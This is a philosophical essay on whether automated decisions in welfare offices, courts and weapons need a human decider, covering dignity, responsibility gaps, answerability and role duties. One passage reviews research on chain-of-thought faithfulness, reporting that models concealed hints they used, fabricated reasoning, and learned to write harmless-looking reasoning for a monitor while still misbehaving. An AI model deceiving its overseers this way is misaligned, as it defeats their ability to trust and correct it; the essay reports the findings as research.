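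One objection is that many human officials give people no recognition either. Susienka largely agrees, and doubts that letting a human override the system protects anyone's dignity, because officials under pressure to be efficient will seldom use the power and may end up just taking the blame. The argument therefore counts against a nominal human reviewer as well as a machine. That is consistent, but it makes the requirement much harder to meet, because hiring people to click "approve" does not satisfy it.

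Some officials actively dislike the people whose cases they decide, so Huq's point that a machine spares people this dislike also counts against Susienka. A defender of the argument can correctly reply that an officer who despises the childcare applicant could have respected her, and so failed in a duty that a program cannot have. But the applicant gains little from an ability that the officer does not use.

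Another objection is that a machine respects people by treating them all alike. Susienka rightly replies that equal treatment is not enough if the machine recognizes no one. An office that threw away every letter unopened would treat its correspondents equally, and Waldron's idea of a *high* rank for everyone explains why that is not enough. But a machine might respond to the letters. To show that it still recognizes no one, Susienka has to rely on the premise that it is not the right kind of agent.

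### What carries over from the debate on weapons

Much of this argument comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015 that machines cannot make moral judgments, which may require moral imagination or moral experience. They argued that even a weapon that attacked only legitimate targets would not be acting for the right reasons. They considered this a strong objection but thought other considerations could outweigh it.

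Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to a person must address him "as a subject". If the weapon chooses the target, nobody seems to address him that way. But Sparrow points out that we could equally treat the weapon as a tool of the officer who launches it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometers away seldom knows whom he will kill either. If he can still address them as subjects, it is hard to see why the officer who launches a robot can't.

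Sparrow therefore moves the objection from the machine to the decision to send it. Sending a robot to kill people, he argues, expresses the attitude that they are vermin. Mutilating a corpse is wrong for a similar reason, because it expresses contempt even though the dead person doesn't suffer. Sparrow admits that what a robot expresses, like what counts as mutilation, depends partly on shared understandings, which makes the case against such weapons weaker than their critics might like. Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, in a reply also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), see no real difference here between autonomous weapons and those armies already accept. They add that if sending soldiers would be permissible, and machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines is consistent with respect.

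The idea of the machine as a tool applies easily to a welfare office. A legislature set the income limit, and officials chose the software. These people are moral agents, and they decided that the office should refuse anyone over the limit. Susienka could object that none of them endorsed the refusal of *this* applicant. But an officer applying the limit could have endorsed only the fact that it applied, which the applicant can see for herself. The objection is stronger where the decider has discretion, because a general rule then does not settle what should happen to the particular person.

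Any disrespect in the childcare case must lie in the office's choice to use the machine, so it depends partly on why the office chose it. A ministry that automates its refusals to avoid hearing from the people it refuses shows them disrespect, but it is much harder to find disrespect in one that automates everything so that parents get an answer the same day. The choice must also mean something to the public. Sparrow could point to widespread hostility to robots that kill, but there is less hostility to point to in civilian life, where people in experiments accepted an algorithm's judgment after a human judge had only glanced at it. If the meaning of the choice depends on convention, it may change as people get used to automated offices.

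Civilians in a war zone might prefer robots to badly trained and racist soldiers, but Sparrow regards their consent as more or less coerced, because the attacker has forced the choice on them. A defendant who asks for an AI judge because the human judges are prejudiced is in a similar, if milder, position. He may be wise to ask, and the court should probably let him, but the state still owes him an unprejudiced human judge. People can freely waive their claim to a human decision only if the human who would otherwise decide is a decent one.

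### If a machine became a moral agent

Susienka argues that an AI system cannot bear moral weight because it has no self-consciousness or emotions, and because it lacks a human body and the shared vulnerability from which compassion can grow. It may be an agent of a sort, since it pursues goals and reacts to its surroundings, but it cannot take moral responsibility.

Some of these reasons may prove less than they seem to. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that none of the four abilities a moral agent needs requires consciousness, in the sense of there being something it is like to be the agent. These abilities are acting intentionally, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. A being that had never felt pain could still know how pain affects what people do, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is wrong. Humans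 also understand the moral importance of experiences they have not had, such as being a refugee.

Semler imagines a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It harms someone, explains why that was wrong and offers compensation. Semler finds it unclear why we shouldn't hold it responsible just because it feels nothing. The usual reply is that the humans in such examples have all felt *something*, and that one needs some experience of pain and pleasure to understand why they matter. Semler concedes that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative. People who think that responsibility depends on emotions will also reject it. Still, the argument gives a reason to doubt that "it cannot be responsible" follows directly from "it feels nothing".

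None of this shows that any present AI system is a moral agent, and Semler expects one to be a long way off. But Semler points out that if someone did build one, opponents of robot judges would have to explain why a moral agent without consciousness is not good enough to pass sentence.

Susienka might appeal to the idea of weight, which suggests that a decision has to burden the decider. An agent without feelings could be responsible for a sentence but would never lose sleep over it. This would exclude the machine, but it is not clear why a defendant is entitled to have his judge lose sleep. Shared vulnerability is a little more promising, because a judge who could herself go to prison knows something about what she is taking away. But humans differ greatly in what they are vulnerable to. A rich and childless official will never need a childcare subsidy, but can surely still show recognition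 respect to someone applying for one. A conscious machine that feared being switched off might share more of a condemned prisoner's situation than some judges do.

Susienka also suggests that even a machine able to bear the weight might lack the obligations that humans have to one another. That may be so, but the case for a *human* would then rest on a special relationship or role rather than on recognition respect as such, which would require only a moral agent. Anyone making that case would need to explain why a state that can appoint a human stranger as someone's judge could not appoint a machine.

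The premise that AI systems are not suitable agents is plausible for now, though its defenders shouldn't rest it on consciousness alone. There is also a danger that people will come to believe AI systems are suitable agents before they are. Susienka notes that people already form attachments to chatbots and may be deceived into thinking that a chatbot has given them recognition.

### What handing over decisions does to the decider

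Susienka also argues that people who hand decisions over degrade their own dignity, because they stop taking what the philosopher John Dewey called "effective responsibility" for themselves and their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence may start to wonder whether the law is right. If a program imposes it, nobody has to face that question, and citizens may gradually lose the habit of asking it and the confidence that their answers matter.

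This means that people have a capacity to reason and choose, and that living in keeping with their dignity involves using it. A lazy judge still has the same worth as a diligent one. In *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, Ulgen similarly argues that respecting people includes not letting technology diminish their ability to judge for themselves.

There is some evidence that AI can weaken people's autonomy. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides a person's autonomy within a field into competence and having values of one's own. AI can weaken competence immediately, because it seldom signals that a particular output is unreliable. A radiologist who sees a patient start breathing during an MRI scan will pause the scan, but someone using an AI system often can't tell when to stop trusting it. Skills may also fade or never develop. Finance professionals reported that as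 they came to rely on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to work unaided. Students who had AI help in reviewing each other's work wrote shorter and more generic comments once the help stopped. Buijsman and colleagues also warn that people's values may shift, without their noticing, toward those that a system favors.

But all these people were working *with* an AI system, much like the humans in a human-in-the-loop process. The evidence therefore supports keeping the AI away from the decider, or carefully designing how they work together, but not adding a human approver to an automated process, since a nominal approver exercises hardly any judgment and may lose the ability to do so. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that some losses of skill don't matter much. Calculators have damaged our mental arithmetic, and a programmer who relies on an assistant may achieve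 more overall. They worry more about losing control over decisions and values. That worry seems right for a judge, but less so for comparing an income with a limit, which is much closer to arithmetic.

It is also odd for the childcare applicant to appeal to the decider's dignity, since she has no duty to wait three weeks so that an officer can stay in practice. Society may have an interest in officials who can still judge, but much of that interest is in results, such as catching later mistakes or reforming bad laws. Apart from such results, the argument is that people should govern themselves by their own judgment even if a machine would govern them equally well. This is a real process-based reason, but it applies better to citizens and legislators than to officers who apply their rules. A parliament that debates which decisions to automate exercises the responsibility that Dewey wanted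 people to keep.

### Whether "dignity" adds anything

A skeptic might say that we could drop the word "dignity". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, whom Tamez and Symons discuss, thinks the modern idea of dignity has no firm foundation and gives little guidance on how to treat anyone. One can restate most of Susienka's argument without the word: someone with great power over another person's life should attend to that person's case, understand what the decision will do to them and take responsibility for it. Susienka denies that dignity reduces to other values, and prefers a broad conception because it keeps several concerns in view. But that breadth makes the claim hard to test, because if a machine could meet the demand for attention, a defender could say that dignity really required responsibility or compassion.

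Dignity does still explain who has the claim. If the claim rests on equal worth, the fraudster has it as much as the model parent, and an office can't withdraw it from people nobody likes. But equal worth doesn't explain what the office has to do for them, or why only a human could do it. The best candidate for that duty in Susienka's argument is taking responsibility for the use of power over someone. The example of the prisoner who stays locked up while another goes free suggests that he most needs a person who will justify that power to him.

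## Accountability and the giving of reasons as the source

People who say that nobody is accountable for a machine's decision may mean that nobody will compensate the people it harms, that nobody deserves the blame, or that nobody has to justify it. An institution can deal with some of these complaints without having a human decide each case.

### Paying, deserving blame and answering

Liability is the easiest to secure. If the childcare program wrongly refuses a thousand parents, the law can make the ministry compensate them even though no official saw their files. We already treat ordinary machines similarly. As *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes, we usually hold the operator responsible, and sometimes the manufacturer if the machine departs from its specification. When several autonomous agents contribute to a loss, it may be hard to say who was responsible, but a legislature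 can still decide who pays, just as insurers routinely pay for accidents without having done anything wrong.

Blame is harder to assign than liability because the person has to deserve it. A law can make an official liable for a mistake she could not have prevented, but it can't make her deserve blame for it.

Answerability doesn't require a mistake, since others can ask a person to justify even a correct decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which takes its definition of answerability from the philosopher Angela Smith, holds that blame follows only if the person can neither justify nor excuse what she did. The childcare applicant has nobody to blame, because the refusal was correct, but she can still want someone to answer for it.

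### The responsibility gap

Much of the philosophical debate about AI and accountability concerns blame. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but a learning machine may act in ways that its manufacturer could neither foresee nor control. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias leaves society with a choice between banning such machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, there may be nobody to blame, because its programmers may have warned that it was unpredictable, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a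 just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

Some philosophers, whom *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls deflationists, think existing institutions can cope with the gap. Others try to fill it. Daniel Tigard asks who should put things right. Trystan Goetze argues that people can be vicariously responsible for a system whose conduct is bound up with their own, much as a parent may have to apologize for a child. John Danaher is concerned with a gap in punishment, since victims may want someone punished when nobody deserves it. Putting a human in the loop also supplies someone to blame, but blaming her when she can't control the system is what *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) calls "scapegoating".

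Groups of humans leave similar gaps in responsibility, though few people would abolish committees for that reason. Suppose an applicant qualifies only if she lives in the district and has a job, and three officials must decide whether she does. One thinks she meets both conditions, another thinks she meets only the residence condition, and the third thinks she meets only the job condition. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one and the panel approves her, although two of the three think she doesn't qualify. If the approval was a mistake, it is hard to say whose it was. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a result by Braham and van Hees that a procedure of roughly this kind can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" of responsibility only if one person dictates the decision.

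The gap in blame also matters only when something goes wrong. If the machine and the officer would both have wrongly refused the same parent, she might be able to blame the officer but not the machine, so part of the objection survives the equal-results test. But the gap gives no reason to prefer a human when the refusal is correct.

Some responsibility gaps, however, don't depend on a mistake. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four, which *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Public accountability is missing when officials can't explain a decision to the citizens it affects, which may happen even if every decision is right.

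### What Tasioulas thinks a judge adds

Tasioulas tests machine judges on consistency in applying the law, a value that ought to suit them. The rule of law, in the narrow sense Tasioulas takes from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and others, requires laws that are general, public, clear and reasonably stable, and officials who follow them. Human judges often fall short. Tasioulas repeats an example from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in which American asylum applications were assigned to judges at random, and one judge admitted 5% while another admitted 88%. A program would at least treat identical applications the same way.

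Tasioulas thinks officials should follow the law mainly because doing so respects people's rational autonomy, meaning their capacity to weigh reasons and act on their own judgment. Someone who knows the law can plan around it, and officials who ignore it make her planning pointless. This raises the question of whether a decision-maker that lacks this capacity can fully respect it in others.

Tasioulas borrows an example from Plato's *Laws*. A slave doctor prescribes what has worked before and explains nothing. A free doctor explains the illness, learns from the patient and treats him only once he agrees. They might prescribe the same medicine, but only the free doctor involves the patient in his own treatment. Tasioulas thinks a machine judge resembles the slave doctor and falls short in explainability, answerability and reciprocity.

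A machine's decision may have no explanation that anyone can give, or only one too technical for the parties to understand. Even an explanation they understand may not justify the decision. A system trained to tell wolves from huskies turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the picture. Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. It may predict very well, but a client doesn't deserve to lose because its law firm usually loses before a certain judge. A machine might also produce a proper justification that had nothing to do with its decision.

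According to Tasioulas, even a machine that could explain its decision perfectly would not be answerable for it, because a machine can't stand back and consider whether to commit itself to anything. A human judge commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully, and to her decision as the one the law requires. Because she makes these commitments on her own judgment, she can take responsibility for the decision and others can ask her to defend it. Someone who loses the case may value this answerability even while thinking the judge badly wrong.

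People still chose the machine, its training data and the cases it would decide. Tasioulas accepts that they must answer for those choices, but distinguishes that from answering for a single decision. Suppose a prisoner asks why a program denied him parole, and its designer replies that it is right ninety-seven times in a hundred. That may justify using the program, but the prisoner still doesn't know why *he* should stay in prison. A judge who had decided his case would have to say something about him. The difference is much smaller under a fixed rule such as the income limit.

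Tasioulas uses "reciprocity" to mean that officials and citizens guide themselves by the same laws and recognize each other as doing so. In a trial, the parties argue about what the law required of them, and the judge has to show that she considered their arguments. The judge and the parties treat each other as human beings who respond to reasons and as members of one political community, which helps explain the appeal of juries. A machine isn't subject to the law it applies, even if it can take account of both sides' arguments. Reciprocity is harder to find in a welfare office than in a courtroom, because the applicant and the officer may never speak to each other.

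Tasioulas concedes that other values can outweigh all of these and wants each proposed use considered separately. He cites court backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who has waited ten years for a judgment might reasonably accept one that no judge is accountable for.

### Whether the reasons have to cause the decision

Volokh deliberately asks a machine judge only for reasons that support its decision, not for the reasons it reached that decision. Tasioulas calls a justification that played no part in the decision "fool's gold".

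A judge could secretly flip a coin and then write a superb opinion for whichever side wins the toss. In some cases, she would reach the same result as a conscientious colleague and publish the same opinion. But nothing the losing party said could have changed the result, so his hearing was a pretense. He has a good complaint about that even when the results are the same, so his complaint passes the equal-results test.

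But it supports only a fairly modest requirement, that the decision would have been different if the reasons had been different. The stated reasons needn't describe everything that went on in the decider's mind. A judge may start with a hunch and look for reasons afterwards, as long as she would drop the hunch if she couldn't find any. The childcare program meets this requirement, since it would have paid the applicant if she had earned thirty-one dollars a week less, and it may do so better than an officer in a hurry. So the causal requirement rules out only those machines whose stated reasons are not their real ones.

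### The syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that AI judges could never give their real reasons as a justification, however accurate they became. In the paper's thought experiment, a Martian knows where every particle in the universe is and can predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. A "syntax monster" makes the same prediction from patterns in earlier texts. One of them replaces the judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the Martian can truthfully say only that, given the arrangement of the particles, a human judge would have ordered it, and the monster can cite only patterns of words. These answers explain the order without offering a justification for it, so Tom could leave "with a chuckle" and not pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI systems are in the same position, because they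 use correlations to predict what humans would regard as right, and the reasons they print are not the basis of their decisions.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets a deliberately low standard for human judges, whose reasons don't have to be good. A judge may simply cite a rule, because even a pointless rule is the kind of thing people offer as a justification. Volokh might reply that a persuasive opinion is enough. But the law often doesn't settle the right result in advance, and then we accept a court's decision partly because the court reached it in a defensible way. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a system that decides from correlations and adds reasons afterwards can't claim this authority, as a court that decides on the basis of reasons can.

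This argument does little for the childcare applicant, because the program that refused her applies a rule and doesn't predict anyone's behavior. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits the argument to systems that work from data, and exempts traffic lights because it is the law, not the light, that tells drivers to stop. One could say the same of a program that reports whether an income is over the limit. (Ebrahimi Afrouzi does object to courts that copy payment orders from software, so the line is not easy to draw.)

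The main premise is also doubtful for some systems that learn from data. A program trained on past judgments more or less predicts what a human judge would say. But developers now also train language models by rewarding correct answers, and many models write out steps of reasoning before they answer. These models still run on statistics, but a judge's brain runs on chemistry, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi rightly says that a judge can still decide for reasons because reasoning happens at a higher level. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that a machine's statistics already *are* its higher level. That may be true of a simple classifier. Whether a language model's decisions also depend on the reasons it gives is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it.

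### What a model's stated reasons are worth

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes that the question should affect the answer through the written reasoning, so that changing the reasoning changes the answer. A common test is to add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it.

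Models often fail this test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers gave models a hint such as "the answer is C". Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, traced its internal workings, and found that it had worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic to get there. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying digits, though it had partly used something more like a lookup table. These findings give Ebrahimi Afrouzi some support, because if a hint can steer a model without appearing in its stated reasons, an applicant's surname might too.

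A model's stated reasons may still matter in some cases. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes research finding that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, but that models may also keep producing steps long after they have settled on an answer. If so, a language model's reasons may be least reliable in easy cases, such as a routine refusal. Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

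Models may also improve. In one comparison that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. *Position* suggests using tests of faithfulness as training objectives. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to the newest systems. Still, Barez and colleagues doubt that progress alone will solve the problem, because a model does many things in parallel that a single line of text can't fully report. Training can even make the problem worse. When developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

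Ebrahimi Afrouzi's claim that no such system could *ever* decide for reasons therefore goes beyond the evidence. But a court that used a language model today would have no good reason to treat the model's opinion as a true account of why it decided as it did. This is a serious objection to machine judges, but it can't support a permanent requirement for a human, because better machines might overcome it.

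### When the reasons run out

In some decisions, the reasons may not favor any option, so even a perfectly faithful machine would have nothing more to find. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) describes a patient choosing between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She may judge that neither is less painful overall. They aren't equally painful either, because then a slightly milder headache would have to be the less painful option, and it may not be. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang adds that flipping a coin is not an acceptable way to choose between options on a par, though it would be if the options could not be compared.

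People can drift into an option or commit to it. In *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Cheng reports Chang's view that someone who commits puts her "very self" behind some feature of an option and so makes that option better. On this view, a woman choosing between Tom, Dick and Harry, who are on a par, makes Harry the best person to spend her life with by committing to him. A machine could predict that she would choose Harry, but it couldn't commit for her. Her commitment would be missing even if the machine also picked Harry, so the argument passes the equal-results test.

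Chang wants AI systems to recognize hard choices and present them to people, a fix described in Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) as expensive but necessary. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current agents can't identify such choices because their developers build them to optimize. Wang also doubts that putting a human in the loop is an adequate remedy, since having to stop and wait for someone often defeats the purpose of automating. That practical worry is fair, but it doesn't show that the machine should choose.

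A bigger problem is whose commitment counts. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski, 2023) says that in hard choices we are authors rather than detectives, and extends the idea to societies that must decide whether to help the worst off or those who would benefit most. But a judge is not the author of the defendant's life. If a short prison term and a long period of supervision are on a par, one judge may commit to prison and another to supervision, and two people who did the same thing will get different sentences. A legislature could commit once, in public, and leave a machine to apply its choice. Similarly, the patient with the headache needs to make her own commitment rather than receive her doctor's. Chang's argument is a good reason for people to make their own hard choices and for citizens to make their society's. It is a weaker reason to have an official decide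 each case, and no reason where the official only compares an income with a limit.

### Judges who rationalize and offices that answer

The obvious reply to Tasioulas and Ebrahimi Afrouzi is that human courts don't meet these standards either. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Stern, a judge on the New South Wales Court of Appeal, points out that juries give no reasons and that nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. Stern adds that where politics influences the courts, it may be hard to be confident that a judge's reasons reflect everything that led to the decision. Since people accept juries, Stern suggests, their real objection to machines may be the lack of a human and moral framework rather than the lack of an explanation.

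Ebrahimi Afrouzi finds the point about juries powerful. One possible reply is that jurors decide only questions of fact, but that would let machines sit on juries. Another is that each juror has reasons, even if they stay secret, but secret reasons don't help a defendant who wants an answer. Juries therefore show that people can accept a legal decision without an explanation, at least when other people made it.

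Judges sometimes rationalize, but this is less damaging, because a judge who hides her real reasons has failed in her duty, as has a court that bewilders defendants. Barez and colleagues point out that we can check people's accounts against documents and other evidence, and that people don't normally receive training that separates what they say from what they think. But they also note that we may inspect a model's workings but not a judge's brain. If such inspection became reliable, a machine's reasons could be easier to trust than a judge's. Tasioulas replies that we can at least hope for a real answer from human courts. That hope has some value to a society that can reform its courts, but little to a defendant whose case is over.

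A better reply is that institutions can answer for decisions that no human made. A minister answers in parliament for thousands of decisions she never saw. A welfare office could let a program refuse the applicant and then, if she asks, have an officer read her file, explain the refusal, and either adopt it as his own or reverse it. The officer would then answer for the particular decision, not just for the design of the system. This would supply most of what Tasioulas finds missing, even though the program decided first.

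Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that everyone who lost would demand such a review, which would make the machine redundant. That seems exaggerated for small, clear refusals, which many people would accept once they had checked the figures. Ebrahimi Afrouzi also warns that overworked reviewers may simply approve what the machine wrote, but an overworked officer who has to approve each refusal before it goes out may do the same.

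For the childcare applicant, then, answerability supports a right to call on an officer afterwards, but not a rule that an officer must decide first. But if the state imprisons a man for three months before anyone can justify it to him, a good justification at the end does not make up for the months without one. Someone should be ready to answer for such a decision before it takes effect, which in practice means that a person has to consider the case first.

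The officer has to be a person for now because answering for a decision involves more than explaining it. A program might explain the refusal, respond to the applicant's objections and even reverse itself. But if she still thinks the office is treating her unjustly, she needs to reach someone who can be persuaded that the decision is indefensible and refuse to stand behind it. A second program could check the first, and a third the second, but somebody must eventually decide whether the office will defend the result. Answerability only requires an official with the authority and an adequate understanding of the case, who needn't be the applicant's own officer or have any particular relationship with her.

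## Duties of relationship, role and practice as the source

Some duties seem to fall on a particular person because of their relationship with someone else or a position they hold. If such a duty requires that person to act, sending a machine does not fulfil it, however well the machine performs. For example, only a friend can visit someone as a friend, whereas an official who answers for a refusal can be a stranger to the applicant.

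### When only one person will do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy pairs each directed duty, which is a duty owed to a particular person, with a claim held by that person. For example, an employee has a claim to her wages if and only if her employer has a duty to her to pay them. The person who holds the claim isn't always the one who benefits. If a man promises his sister that he will visit their aunt, the aunt gets the visit, but he owes it to his sister, and she can release him. Darwall, in *Bipolar Obligation*, traces this to an authority that only the person owed the duty has. *The Significance of a Duty’s Direction* adds that this person may decide, within limits, how much it matters that the duty is performed.

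None of this determines who has to do the work. The employer owes the wages, but payroll software can pay them and the employee lacks nothing. If he has insulted her, though, he owes her his own acknowledgment that he wronged her. If a program writes and sends an apology that he never reads, he has not apologized, even if every word is right. A duty requires personal performance when someone's own act, attention or commitment is part of what he owes, and not just a way of delivering it.

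Stocker (2008), in *La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines*, the French translation of a 1976 essay, gives the best-known example. A patient is recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits her again. She tells him what a good friend he is to cross town so often. Smith protests that he only tries to do his duty. She takes this for modesty, but as they talk she realizes he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or because he knew nobody who needed cheering up more and was easier to cheer up, rather than because they are friends.

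The visit now disappoints her. Stocker uses the example against ethical theories whose reasons would spoil love and friendship if people acted on them directly. Someone who visits a friend to do the most good would visit anyone else who would benefit as much, so the friend is replaceable. Her complaint also passes the equal-results test. Learning the truth upsets her, which is a result, but what upsets her was already true while she was enjoying the visit.

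Suppose Smith sends a machine to visit his friend in hospital, and it talks better than he does and cheers her up just as much. If he sends it to save himself the trip, she will probably be more disappointed than if he had visited out of duty. But she would be just as disappointed if he had paid a student to go, because she wants Smith, not just any human. If Smith is stuck abroad and spends a week teaching the machine her favorite jokes because he can't bear to think of her lying there bored, the machine expresses his care, much as flowers would. She might reasonably prefer it to the dutiful visit. And if the hospital lends a machine to every bored patient, no friend has let her down.

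The example therefore supports a duty for Smith in particular, which is much narrower than a requirement that some human take part. It also shows the limits of a rule, which could make Smith visit but could not make him visit for her sake. If a hospital required friends to visit, many of them would, like Smith, come for some reason other than the patient's sake.

Attending to someone out of duty still has some value. Stocker accepts that people can feed the sick well whatever their motives, and suggests that duty can secure a minimum of help in a family when affection weakens. A patient would be unlikely to feel betrayed if she learned that a nurse had sat with her because it was part of the job. The nurse never claimed to be her friend, so whatever she owes the patient must come from her role.

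### How a role creates duties

The philosopher Michael Hardimon holds that a role's function determines what its duties require, and that their force "flows from the role". Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, contrasts this with the simple voluntarist view that people have only the institutional duties they have freely promised or contracted to perform. Simmons defends a more careful version of the traditional view against Hardimon.

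The dispute matters more for daughters and citizens than for judges, doctors and teachers, who agreed to take on their roles. But that agreement doesn't settle what the role involves. If a teacher agrees to do whatever the school asks of its teachers, and the school asks her to supervise a tutoring program, her agreement gives her no reason to teach in person.

A role may also bind those who care about it. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011) argues that someone who identifies with a role has a weighty reason to carry out its duties, because doing so gives her meaning and self-determination. This may explain why many doctors would hate to hand their work to a machine. But the reason is the doctor's and gives the patient no claim. A doctor who thinks of medicine as just a job would also lack this reason, though her patients are surely owed as much as any other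 doctor's.

Moreau (2023), in *Morality and Institutional Role Obligations*, does more to explain what role-holders owe to the people their roles affect. She thinks that roles create duties in several ways. Some roles coordinate people who already have a general duty. The role of taxpayer, for example, gives each citizen a definite share in helping others. Institutions may also determine what a general duty requires in a particular setting. A student who wants to thank a professor for a reference may give a moderately priced bottle of wine, but not a bottle of perfume.

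A role can also create a duty by giving one person power over others. A commanding officer may be the only person who knows the whole mission, and her soldiers have to obey her. Because the army has made them depend on her, she owes them more care than she owes strangers. She can't pass this duty to another soldier who is better placed to protect them. The duty also doesn't depend on whether the war is just. If the cause is bad enough, she should stop fighting, but Moreau thinks she still has to lead her soldiers to safety, see that they have supplies and explain her decision. Her duty is pro tanto, and part of it remains even when other reasons outweigh it.

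This argument requires whoever has the power to take care, but it doesn't require that a human have that power. It seems to support human decision-makers because a better-placed substitute may not take over, but it starts from power that the officer already has. If the army put a machine in command, no officer would have the power, so no officer would have this duty. The soldiers' claim would presumably be against whoever put the machine there. Similarly, the childcare applicant depends on the ministry whether an officer or a program applies the income limit.

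Moreau's most unusual suggestion is that stories can create role duties. Among the Métis, an Indigenous people in Canada, a harvester must ask an animal's permission before killing it, promise to waste nothing and offer tobacco in exchange for its life. The community's stories present harvester and animal as equals who exchange gifts. A machine could put the tobacco on the ground, but the harvester would then seem not to have asked or given anything. The duty mostly requires him to do these things himself. Readers who doubt that stories can create duties will not be persuaded, and Moreau admits that there may be little more to say to them.

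An instrumentalist would deny that any of these duties has independent force, holding that a role duty binds only because it helps a valuable institution. A human in the role would then have no special importance once a machine served the institution equally well. Moreau objects that the instrumentalist is wrong about whom the duty is owed to, because grown children owe help to their parents, not to the institution of the family. On the instrumentalist view, the duty would also lapse whenever the institution could manage without it. Both objections are persuasive about families, but less so about a welfare officer's duty to check incomes, which has little point apart from making the benefit system work.

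### Handing over the work but not the duty

Despite the name, a "non-delegable" duty in English law usually doesn't require the person who owes it to act in person, as the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) shows. In July 2000, a ten-year-old got into difficulties during a school swimming lesson and suffered a serious brain injury. The pupil blamed the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, who were supplied by an independent contractor and not employed by the education authority. The court had to decide whether the authority could be liable for their negligence.

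Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, said that a school may owe its pupils a duty to ensure that anyone who takes over part of its task is careful, as well as a duty to take care in what its own staff do. This further duty arises when a patient, a child or someone similarly vulnerable is already in the defendant's care and has no control over how the defendant carries out its obligations. The defendant keeps the duty even if someone else does the work, which "may well be delegable, and usually is".

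The law can even forbid the person who has the duty from doing the work themselves. Lord Sumption quotes a judge in a 1930s coal mine case, who said that an owner without the technical qualifications to make the mine safe *must* act through someone who has them. None of these judges was thinking of software, but the same reasoning would suggest that a hospital with a machine that read scans better than its staff should use the machine and remain liable for the mistakes.

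Someone with a non-delegable duty in this sense remains liable for it but may have someone else carry it out. Even Moreau's commanding officer, who can't give up responsibility for her soldiers, can surely send a sergeant to count the rations. One test of whether a duty requires more than seeing that something gets done is whether the recipient would lack anything if another competent human did it. Smith's friend would, but a pupil whose teacher is ill usually gets a substitute, and a patient who stays overnight usually gets a different doctor in the morning, without anyone having wronged them.

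Patients who accept a substitute doctor can still object to a machine, but not because their own doctor had to treat them. They have to argue that only a human can fill the role, and the role's existence alone doesn't show that.

### Seneca's doctor

In *On Benefits*, the Roman philosopher Seneca asks why we still owe something to our doctor and our teacher after we have paid them. First Things' *What's Owed?* describes his contrast with a ship's pilot, whose foresight keeps the passengers from drowning but to whom they owe only the fare. The fact that health is worth more than any fee explains only part of the difference, because the pilot saves lives too. The philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe, in the Blog of the APA's *What is Clinical Medicine?*, quotes a further answer, that the doctor and the teacher "turn into a friend". The fee covers the treatment but not goodwill toward this particular patient,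 so a doctor who shows no such goodwill is owed nothing more than the fee.

Seneca's remark shows that the idea behind many process-based arguments is much older than computers. People have long felt that a doctor can care for them in a way that a pilot doesn't, and that they still owe the doctor something after paying the fee. But the remark doesn't show that patients are entitled to such care, because it concerns what the patient owes the doctor. We are usually most grateful for what someone did not have to do. If the doctor's friendship is a gift, a hospital that provides good treatment without it has still met its obligations to the patient.

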